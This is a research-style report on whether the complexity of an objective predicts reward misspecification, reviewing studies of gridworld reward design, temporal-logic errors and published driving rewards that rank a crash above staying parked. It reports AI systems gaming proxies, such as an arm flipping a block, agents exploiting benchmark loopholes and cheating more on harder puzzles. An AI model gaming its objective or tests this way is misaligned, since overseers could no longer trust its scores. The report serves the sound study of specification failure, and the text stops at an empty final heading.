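# Measures of how complex an objective is, and whether they predict specification failure

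## Four measures of complexity and what counts as a specification failure

An AI system's objective is whatever people set it to achieve or maximize. It can be a reward function (a rule that gives a learning system a number for each step or outcome, which the system learns to maximize in total), a suite of software tests, a checklist or a written set of rules. The intended objective is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The two rarely match exactly, so the system's objective is a proxy for the intended one. A specification failure is a proxy that ranks some worse outcome above a better one, as judged by the intended objective. When a system then scores well on the proxy while doing worse on the intended objective, researchers call it reward hacking.

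A common explanation for these failures is that the objectives are complex. This suggests the hypothesis that the more complex an objective is, the more often people misspecify it, or the worse the results when they do. Arguments for this hypothesis use at least four different ideas of complexity: how long the objective takes to state, how many features of the world it depends on, how much it changes with circumstances, and how much people lose when it is slightly off. An objective can score high on one and low on another.

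### Where the hypothesis comes from

An older form of the idea appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. The paper lists six sources of reward hacking, which it illustrates with an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and so might close its eyes. Under one of these sources, "complicated systems", it argues that a workable hack becomes much more likely as a system grows more complex, just as bugs become much more likely in a more complex program.

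But the complexity in that comparison is "the complexity of the agent and its available strategies", not the complexity of the objective. On this argument, a one-line reward becomes riskier when a more capable agent pursues it, even if the reward stays the same. Amodei and colleagues mention the objective only briefly, a page later, when they say the problem may become more severe "with more complicated reward functions" and with agents that act over longer timescales. This claim is only about severity, and they offer no way to measure it. They come closer to the modern hypothesis when they discuss side effects. A designer can penalize a robot for knocking over a vase, but there may be too many different "vases" to name them all.

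By 2020 the claim had shifted to the complexity of the task. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail, researchers become more likely to build in false assumptions. In one of their examples, though, the simpler reward failed. Researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The hypothesis therefore only makes sense if "complex" describes the intended objective, because applying it to the proxy reward would have favored the simpler one, which failed.

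Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are blunter in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They start from the premise that human preferences are "too complex to codify", so AI systems always run on misspecified objectives. They take this complexity as given and study its consequences.

### A thermostat

The objective of a thermostat set to hold 20 °C could be written as a reward function. Each minute, the reward is minus the number of degrees between the sensor reading and 20, so a reading of 20 °C gives 0 and a reading of 17 °C gives −3. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions, such as "heat below 19.5, stop above 20.5". A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy, such as last night's readings and switchings. Its return is the sum of its rewards, though most formal work gives later rewards slightly less weight.

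The household wants to be comfortable at an affordable cost. If the sensor is above a radiator, it can read 20 degrees while the bedroom is at 15, so a cold house gets a perfect score on the proxy.

### The four measures

**Description length** is the length of the shortest complete statement of an objective in a fixed language. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, K(U), the length of the shortest program that takes any outcome and prints the value the objective U gives it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define a function's complexity this way and suggest picturing an ordinary Python interpreter with no imported packages. The thermostat's reward fits in sixteen characters of Python, `-abs(reading-20)`, because someone has already supplied the variable `reading`. A program that had to work from camera images of the house would be far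 longer.

Switching languages adds at most a constant to K(U), the length of a translator between the two languages, whatever the objective. That constant is negligible for a very long objective, but the translator would be much longer than the thermostat's objective, so K(U) cannot settle which of two one-line rewards is more complex. K(U) also cannot be computed in general. Writing a program for an objective gives an upper bound on K(U), but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists.

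In practice people therefore count lines, words or parameters, which can be very inaccurate measures. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on at most 300,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit, so the data contained at most 300,000 bits about the preferences behind it. The parameter count is thousands of times larger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* avoids this problem by using the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is a lower bound on the number of bits the designer must supply to produce that proxy. Unlike K(U), though, this measures how much the designer has conveyed rather than how much there is to convey.

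**Relevant variables** are the features of the world that affect an outcome's value, and the measure counts the features in the smallest set that determines U. The thermostat's objective depends only on its temperature reading. The household's real objective depends on the temperature in each room, who is home, the hour, and the price of gas. But the count also depends on how one divides the world into variables. "Temperature in the house" is one variable, while "temperature in each of eight rooms" is eight. Temperature and humidity are two variables, but a weather service can combine them into a single "feels like" figure.

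Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, base a version of the hypothesis on this count. Quality has N dimensions, an evaluation covers K of them, and the incompleteness of the evaluation is (N − K)/N. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that responds to the evaluation never puts more effort than it ideally should into the unchecked dimensions, and normally puts in less. This result doesn't depend on the size of N. An objective with 100 dimensions, 99 of them checked, has an incompleteness of 0.01, while one with two dimensions, one of them checked, has 0.5. More variables lead to more failure only if coverage (the share of what matters that the proxy checks) falls as N rises. Wang and Huang argue that this happens for agents with tools, because each pair of interacting tools adds a dimension. If every pair interacts, ten tools give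 at least 55 dimensions and twenty give at least 210, and evaluation budgets seldom grow that fast.

Even coverage can mislead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, a proxy that rewards all three equally omits nothing but still fails, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen (worth 3). The objective has three variables in every case, and whether the proxy fails depends on how large the differences it omits or flattens are compared with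 the ones it keeps.

**Context-dependence** is the degree to which the ranking of two outcomes changes with circumstances. It can be measured as the share of outcome pairs whose order reverses between contexts. "Hold 20 °C" scores zero because it ranks 20 above 18 and 18 above 16, day or night. The people in the house might rank the temperatures 20, 18, 16 by day and 18, 16, 20 when asleep. Two of the three pairs reverse, so the score is 0.67. The score depends on which outcomes and contexts one samples. It also falls to zero if one writes the context into the outcome. If "20 °C while everyone sleeps" and "20 °C at noon" count as different outcomes, no ranking ever reverses, but the complexity remains as one more relevant variable in the objective.

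**Fragility** is how much intended value people lose when a system optimizes a slightly wrong objective. Regret is the intended value of the best available behaviour minus that of the behaviour the proxy produces. The fragility of U at error size e is the largest regret over all proxies within distance e of U. If the household wants 20 degrees and the dial is set to 21, it loses one point a minute. With an error of two degrees it loses two points a minute, so the thermostat is robust by this measure.

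That calculation measures distance in degrees on the dial. If distance is instead measured in characters of code, deleting the minus sign from -abs(reading-20) is an error of size one, but the best policy is then to get as far from 20 °C as the boiler allows. More standard distances have the same problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward multiplied by a tiny number and the same reward multiplied by minus that number can be made arbitrarily close under the ordinary (L2) distance, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

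Their remedy is a family of distances that first remove differences with no effect on the ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains one version, in which 0 means that two reward functions rank policies in roughly the same order, 1 means roughly the opposite order, and almost all pairs are near 0.5. *STARC* tested its distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier distances.

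They also prove that, within a given environment, a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret divided by the range of the true reward. Regret here covers any switch from one policy to another that does not lower the proxy reward. The constants in the bounds are the same for every reward function, so under these distances all objectives in one environment are about equally fragile, within constant factors. This makes fragility awkward as a measure of complexity, because a claim that one objective is more fragile than another depends on the choice of distance. Anyone who makes such a claim should explain why designers make errors that are small under the chosen distance.

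### Three ways to measure failure

The most direct way is to ask people which of two trajectories is better and see whether the proxy agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. With P pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, Q on which they disagree, X tied only under the reward and Y tied only for the person, it equals

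(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The score runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while a person would likely rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The harm from the one wrong pair depends on the car's options. If a guaranteed safe trip is available, a car maximising expected return takes it and the error does no harm. If the only options are the gamble and staying parked, the car takes the gamble, which a person would likely reject. The score also depends on which trajectories people compare, and a narrow sample can miss errors elsewhere.

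A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), by Muslimani, Du and colleagues, gives some evidence that the coefficient tracks performance. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Six saw the coefficient after every change and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the second group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with so few people the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Agents trained on the simulator's default reward landed on the pad in 100% of runs.

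*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines misspecification without a score, by whether a proxy reverses any pair of policies. Applied to all possible behaviour, this yes-or-no test would find failure nearly everywhere, for simple and complex objectives alike. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every proxy reverses some pair unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. For example, rewarding the cleaning robot only for the attic and bedroom was safe as long as it either cleaned a room or didn't. If it can act at random, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0, although always cleaning the kitchen is worth twice as much. A useful count therefore has to be limited to behaviour that systems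 produce.

Regret, the second way to measure failure, is the size of the shortfall from the best case. A shortfall need not be harmful, however. If the house would sit at 8 °C unheated, a thermostat set to 19 has a regret of one point a minute but still does eleven points a minute better than no heating. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* therefore proposes two other reference points. One is the value of deploying no agent, and performance below it is detrimental. The other is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is typically far worse. Performance is more catastrophic the closer it falls to this second level. A robot that breaks a vase does harm, but its performance stays far above that level.

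The third way is to track the gap between the proxy score and the true score. It suits learned rewards, where researchers can use a large fixed "gold" model in place of the human. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. As optimization moves a policy further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, the gold score first rises, roughly with the square root of that distance, and later declines. A widening gap is not a failure by itself, because the gold score may still be rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. The point where the gold score starts to fall is a better sign of failure. Outside such set-ups, researchers often can't measure the gap because they have no true score.

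### How often, and how badly

The hypothesis could be right about the frequency of failures and wrong about their severity, or the reverse. A long checklist might fail often in small ways, while a single crude target might fail rarely but ruinously. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of failure by 2020, but these don't give a failure rate because nobody recorded the objectives that worked.

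Benchmark rates do have denominators, but they mix different kinds of failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling four of these: exploiting learned rewards, gaming visible tests, tampering with the environment where code runs, and neglecting whatever isn't measured. It also cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. Both models were tested on the same benchmark, so the difference reflects the models and their training, not the complexity of their tasks.

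### What a fair test needs

Complexity has to be measured before anyone knows about the failure, because people add conditions to an objective after seeing it fail. The Lego task seemed to involve only one height until the arm flipped the block, and afterwards it had three conditions. An analyst who scores complexity from post-mortems will find that failed objectives were complex, even if they were no more complex than objectives that didn't fail.

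The strength of optimization must also stay fixed, because two objectives that received different amounts of training or feedback cannot be compared on complexity alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would miss. Aouad and colleagues used the same gold model throughout, yet the attainable gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of the divergence budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

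The size of a task can also affect cheating, even when the objective is no more complex. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat available in each. For most models and games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty, although the goal of solving the puzzle was no more complex at the hardest level than at the easiest. Tools make it similarly hard to separate the complexity of the objective from other causes. In Wang and Huang's model, more tools add dimensions of quality, but they also give the agent more strategies, and the 2016 comparison with software bugs pointed to those extra strategies as the cause.

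Some failures don't come from the objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks investigators to trace each failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before blaming the objective. Repeated runs help with this because a flawed objective should push errors in the same direction each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies from run to run, and found that the varying part made up a larger share the longer models reasoned and acted. Complex objectives often come with long tasks, so a raw count of failures would wrongly attribute some of this variation to the objective.

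Fragility needs one more precaution because it is defined by how much is lost when an objective is slightly wrong. The claim that fragile objectives fail severely is therefore nearly circular unless fragility and failure are measured separately. A researcher could alter an objective in small, preset ways, record the regret in one group of environments, and then use that regret to predict the losses caused by proxies that other people wrote for other environments.

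## A gridworld reward with four numbers

Hungry Thirsty is a small simulated world in which an agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and each meal prevents hunger for one step. When the agent isn't thirsty, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The intended objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

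Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for this world by setting four numbers, [*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*]. The agent receives *a* for each step when it is hungry and thirsty, *b* when it is hungry but not thirsty, *c* when it is thirsty but not hungry, and *d* when it is neither. The straightforward choice, [0, 0, 1, 1], matches the intended objective exactly because it gives one point for every step without hunger. Every available learning algorithm could learn from it.

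The objective is very simple. Participants chose each of the four numbers from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so a reward takes about 21 bits to write down, ignoring an overall scaling factor. The intended objective has one relevant variable, hunger, and no context-dependence, because a step without hunger is worth the same at any time and place. Its fragility depends on where the food is.

### What the designers submitted

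The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. While an agent trained, its designer could watch side-by-side graphs of the true score and the designer's own reward. Anyone whose final agent ranked in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

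To separate bad rewards from bad learning, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward directly. They called a reward valid if this policy scored as well on the true objective as the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, 14 (47%) were. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, which required a reward that worked in every layout. The test is pass or fail, so it doesn't measure how badly a reward failed.

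Almost everyone (about 97%) made the reward more complicated than the task by adding hints, such as a bonus for not being thirsty or a penalty for being hungry, although no algorithm needed them. Practitioners call this reward shaping and use it to speed up learning. Here, it usually turned an objective with one relevant variable into a proxy with two.

### Why drinking for ever can win

One participant wrote the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which leaves the agent hungry.

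Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the worst layout on a four-by-four grid, and that an agent drinking at every step never becomes thirsty. Staying at the water earns 0.3 a step, or 60 over 200 steps. A successful trip to the food and back takes 29 steps on average:

- nine steps to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- nine meals, on average, before thirst returns: 9 × 1.0 = 9
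- one last meal that leaves the agent fed but thirsty: −0.35
- nine steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × −1.0 = −9
- one drink: 0.3

The trip earns 2.65, and staying at the water for the same 29 steps earns 8.7. Most trips go worse, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%, and an agent that becomes thirsty on the way has to turn back. Counting those failed trips, an agent that keeps trying to fetch food earns about −17 over 200 steps. It would spend about 45 of those steps without hunger, which is the true objective, while the agent at the water would spend none.

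The four numbers match the designer's ranking of the states, in which being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being only hungry is better than being only thirsty, and being both is worst. 83% of participants described setting their numbers by how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time. Booth and colleagues concluded that this neglect of accumulation was the main cause of the invalid rewards. A learning agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it may earn more from a mediocre state that it can hold for 200 steps than from an excellent one that it can reach only briefly. Being free of thirst is useful here only because it lets the agent eat. The sum already includes the later meals, so a separate reward for being free of thirst counts the same benefit twice.

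The explanation fits the worked example well, but ranking states did not always lead to a failed reward. About 25 people ranked states and only 16 rewards failed, so at least nine of them still wrote a valid reward.

### The same numbers at different distances

Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], was valid with food and water in adjacent corners and invalid with them in opposite corners. When the food is three steps away, a successful trip takes 17 steps and earns 11.35, more than the 8.5 earned by staying at the water for the same number of steps. When the food is nine steps away, the trip takes 29 steps and earns 14.05, less than the 14.5 earned by staying. This participant had even said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

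The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid. After seeing them struggle, Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid. The table lists the results with two calculated figures. The first is the chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty. The second is the largest bonus for being hungry but not thirsty that a designer could add to [0, 0, 1, 1] before staying at the water became the better policy. This calculation uses the same assumption about drinking and ignores discounting.

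| Grid | Steps from water to food | Valid rewards | Chance of arriving before thirst | Largest safe bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 73% | 0.71 |
| 6 × 6 | 5 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 59% | 0.57 |
| 4 × 4 | 9 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 39% | 0.37 |
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 19% | 0.17 |

A bonus of 0.3 is harmless in three of these layouts and disastrous in the fourth. The objective is the same in all four, including its length and variables, so its fragility comes from the distance between food and water.

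In the opposite-corner layouts, 10 of 18 rewards failed on the larger grid and 4 of 12 on the smaller one, but these samples are too small to prove much. If grid size made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 28% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Participants also weren't assigned to the grids at random. The comparison between near and far food is much stronger because it tests the same 30 rewards twice. At least 11 of them worked with food close to the water and failed with it far away.

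### Failures of learning

A valid reward can still produce a bad agent. Booth and colleagues also checked whether designers had overfit their rewards by tuning them to one algorithm and its settings. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the adjacent layout. The researchers retrained agents on all of these people's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward they had tried and rejected clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. With an algorithm called DDQN, one person's rejected reward, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while their submitted reward, [−5, 15, 5, 100], gave 0.2.

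This definition of overfitting is broad because one better result with any of the three algorithms counts, even if the final reward suited the algorithm its designer had chosen. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted.

Overfitting is also not a specification failure, because a reward ranks outcomes the same way whichever algorithm learns from it. In one set of runs, agents trained on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] totalled 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with the DDQN algorithm, and 107 with A2C. Someone who saw only the A2C agents might have blamed the reward. In a larger experiment with 5,196 rewards, changing the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 changed the ranking of the rewards almost completely (the rank correlation was 0.07).

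Designers who work by trial and error can easily confuse these two problems, and most work that way. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, which is also the usual method for designing rewards for driving. Seven of the 24 had seen their agent exploit a loophole in that reward. Unlike most collections of failures, this survey reports the total number of cases as well as the failures, but it does not relate the loopholes to task complexity.

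### Choosing a reward and stating a goal

People also struggle to judge four-number rewards written by someone else. In their 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, mostly taken from the earlier participants, and asked which would train the better agent. Unaided, they chose correctly 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw each reward's trajectory alignment coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The researchers had picked pairs that differed in scale or that ranked states by immediate reward, so ordinary pairs might be easier to judge.

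We can't tell from the Lunar Lander study, which used eight weights, whether eight numbers are harder to get right than four. Practitioners without the coefficient changed their weights 50 times on average, but Muslimani and colleagues measured success by how often agents landed on the pad, which can't be compared with a share of valid rewards.

In a more direct comparison, the shorter kind of objective had the higher failure rate. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people, most of whom had never taken an AI course, videos of simple robot tasks and asked them to specify the behaviour in two ways. A goal was a list of facts that should hold at the end, chosen from six or seven. A reward was a table in which participants could score each combination of a fact and one of four or five actions. Participants got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong.

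The most common mistake with goals was to list something that was true only partway through the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to show when each fact stopped being true. In a new group of five people, the error rates were 27% for goals and 33% for rewards. The tasks and the two formats had not changed, so the first group had most likely misunderstood what a goal was. As in Hungry Thirsty, people were more likely to put too much into an objective than to leave something out.

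### Short specifications in temporal logic

Engineers sometimes use temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, to specify what a robot or program must do. Linear temporal logic, the standard version, adds a few operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Most simple requirements can be written in it as a one-line formula.

Even so, people often get them wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested two classes of university students who had studied the language and 29 researchers who had seen it before. When translating English into formulas, each class got 47% of its answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, the classes got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Greenman and colleagues had picked questions that exposed misunderstandings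 in an earlier round, so these error rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

The most common error in writing specifications was to leave out an "always". Without it, a rule such as "if the door is open, the engine is off" applies only to the first moment. Some people instead added an operator they didn't need. They wrote "always red, until not red", which rules out every case where the light starts red, because a light that is always red never stops being red. In both cases one operator was enough to make the specification wrong, much as one number was in Hungry Thirsty.

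In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether longer specifications cause more errors, using signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical thresholds. Sixty-two people, some with training in formal methods, judged whether a specification guaranteed that the blue team would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. They could answer that it did, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

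They tended to approve whatever they read. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the ones a safety check most needs to catch. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether practice helped, using active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and the groups that used active learning did not differ significantly from one that didn't.

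The specifications in the 2023 experiment ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, with two to four levels of nesting. Errors rose slightly with length and nesting, but neither significantly predicted whether people answered correctly. Familiarity with formal methods, education and whether the specification was valid were all significant predictors, and Siu and colleagues suggest that these stronger influences may have hidden an effect of complexity. Their longest specification was also short for robotics, where all but the simplest behaviour needs more rules, so the experiment can't rule out an effect among much longer specifications.

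## Published reward functions for self-driving cars and simulated robots

Driving is a much more complex objective than keeping an agent fed in a gridworld. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes that affect how good a drive is: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. How two drives rank also depends on the region's driving culture and on whether the ranking reflects the interests of manufacturers, passengers or regulators.

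"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and reconstructs ten of the reward functions in detail, usually through correspondence with the researchers. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

Knox and colleagues then applied eight checks. In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) treat five as tests for flaws: rewards for how to drive rather than results, rankings that people would reverse, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes that a trained car exploits, and missing attributes. The other three are warning signs: two terms that measure the same thing, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

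All ten rewards were judged to lack at least one of the eight attributes. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping, for example by rewarding a car for overtaking or penalising it for leaving the middle of the lane. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues tested how reward functions rank a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway against a car that stays parked. They presume everyone would choose the parked car. The comparison applies to nine of the ten reward functions (collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth one's task), and seven of those nine rank the drive that crashes higher.

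The other two rewards can still accept too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, which is the chance *p* of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = *p* × G(success) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and others, is for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 at each step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for arriving. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and covers about 20 metres, which gives these returns:

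- success, after 20 steps: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crash halfway, after 10 steps: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- parked until the 20-second limit, for 100 steps: −1

Solving for *p* gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835, which is about five successful crossings for every crash. Including the half-crossing that ends in the crash, this comes to 5.6 crossings, or 0.11 km, per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes slightly less often, every 120 metres, scores higher than one that stays parked.

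The stricter of the two rewards has its indifference point at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive as safely as these teenagers. The human figure is rough, since it combines police-reported collisions with a separate estimate that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, but it would have to be too high by a factor of about 2,000 to match the stricter reward's indifference point.

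### Whether rewards with more attributes fail more

Knox and colleagues did not compare their results with the number of attributes in each reward. The table below was compiled for this report from the formulas and returns in their appendices. Each reward is named after the first author and year of the paper that used it.

| Reward | Task | Attributes | Return for crash | Return for parking | Crash ranked below parking | Km per collision accepted |
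| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaritz 2018 | Racing game | 1 to 3 | 532,980 | 0 | No | Any |
| Cai 2019 | Driving through a crowd | 3 | −2,342 | −120 | Yes | 1.02 |
| Isele 2018 | Intersection | 3 | −10.1 | −1 | Yes | 0.11 |
| Min 2019 | Highway | 4 | 674 | 0 | No | Any |
| Toromanoff 2020 | City streets | 4 | 599 | 25 | No | Any |
| Chen 2019 | Roundabout | 5 | 601.5 | −50 | No | Any |
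| Dosovitskiy 2017 | City streets | 5 | 501 | 0 | No | Any |
| Liang 2018 | City streets | 5 | 16,900 | 0 | No | Any |
| Wang 2020 | City streets | 7 | 174.8 | −3,711 | No | Any |

"Any" means that the reward ranks driving above parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway. The crash return printed in Cai 2019 is −515.71, but the paper's formula gives about −2,342. The 1.02 km figure is calculated from the formula.

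The table seems to support the hypothesis. All six rewards with four or more attributes fail, while two of the three with fewer pass. The short reward that fails is Jaritz 2018, whose simplest version is just the car's speed along the road. Knox and colleagues point out that real-world safety standards don't apply to a racing game.

But nine cases are very few. If passing had nothing to do with the number of attributes, both passes would fall among the three shortest rewards one time in 12, or one time in 28 without the racing game. These odds make the pattern look stronger than it is, because they use a cut-off chosen after seeing the results. The counts also depend on how the terms are divided. Wang 2020 has three terms for each step and four for different ways a trip can end. If only the three step terms count, the odds rise to one in six.

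Reward shaping separates the passes from the failures better than the attribute count does. Cai 2019 and Isele 2018 are the only two of the nine without it. Most designers in the four-number study also added unnecessary hints, and many of the resulting rewards failed. Shaping usually adds attributes, so the table can't show whether shaping or the attribute count explains the failures, but the formulas show what went wrong in each case.

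### Weights and running totals

Dosovitskiy 2017 is the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car gains 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It loses 2 if it moves fully onto the pavement, 2 if it moves fully into the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Suppose a car on a 1 km trip reaches 60 km/h, then swerves into the other lane and crashes halfway. Its return is

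500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501.

A parked car gets a reward of 0 and a completed trip gets 1,003. Raising the crash penalty above 501 would rank the crash below parking, with the same five attributes and a formula of about the same length.

That penalty would fail on a longer trip, because the points for distance grow with the trip while the crash penalty stays fixed. A penalty of 600 is large enough for a 1 km trip but too small for a 1.2 km trip. To require driving as safe as the drunk teenagers', the penalty on 1 km trips would have to be about 2 million, enough for one crash to cancel out the points from nearly 2,000 successful trips.

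Raising the crash penalty would also repair Chen 2019 (from 10 to above roughly 660), Liang 2018 (from 100 to above roughly 17,000) and Min 2019 (from 10 to above roughly 680). For the other three failures, the natural repair is an extra term, which would make the rewards more complex. Jaritz 2018 has no crash penalty, while Wang 2020 and Toromanoff 2020 apply the same penalty to a crash as to a car that stands still for too long.

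Changes outside the formula, such as to when an episode ends, can also reverse the ranking. Under Isele 2018, a parked car loses 0.01 a step, so after 202 seconds it has lost as much as a car that crashed. With a time limit longer than that, this reward would also fail. Toromanoff 2020 gives a parked car 0.25 a step, but Knox and colleagues assume that the simulator ends the episode after ten seconds at a standstill. If the car could stay parked for just over four minutes, it would outscore the crash and the reward would pass.

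How large a crash penalty must be also depends on the discount factor. Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, but nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. At a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for 5% of its penalty. The penalty needed to make the CARLA trip worse than parking then rises from 501 to about 3,200.

A car trained on the CARLA reward has no incentive to crash when it can arrive safely, because a completed trip scores twice as much. The flaw matters when every available drive is dangerous, as in a severe storm, because setting out still scores higher than staying parked. Ordinary tests could easily miss this. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers, perhaps because designers working by trial and error had already caught them.

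The table also can't fully test the hypothesis, because it counts the terms in each proxy, while the intended objective, a good drive, is about equally complex in most of the nine cases. A full test would apply the same checks to published rewards for simpler tasks. Still, the comparison that seven rewards got wrong involves a crash, which six of the seven already penalised. The comparison has little to do with what makes driving complex, such as traffic law, fuel or passenger comfort.

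### Simple and complex rewards for the same task

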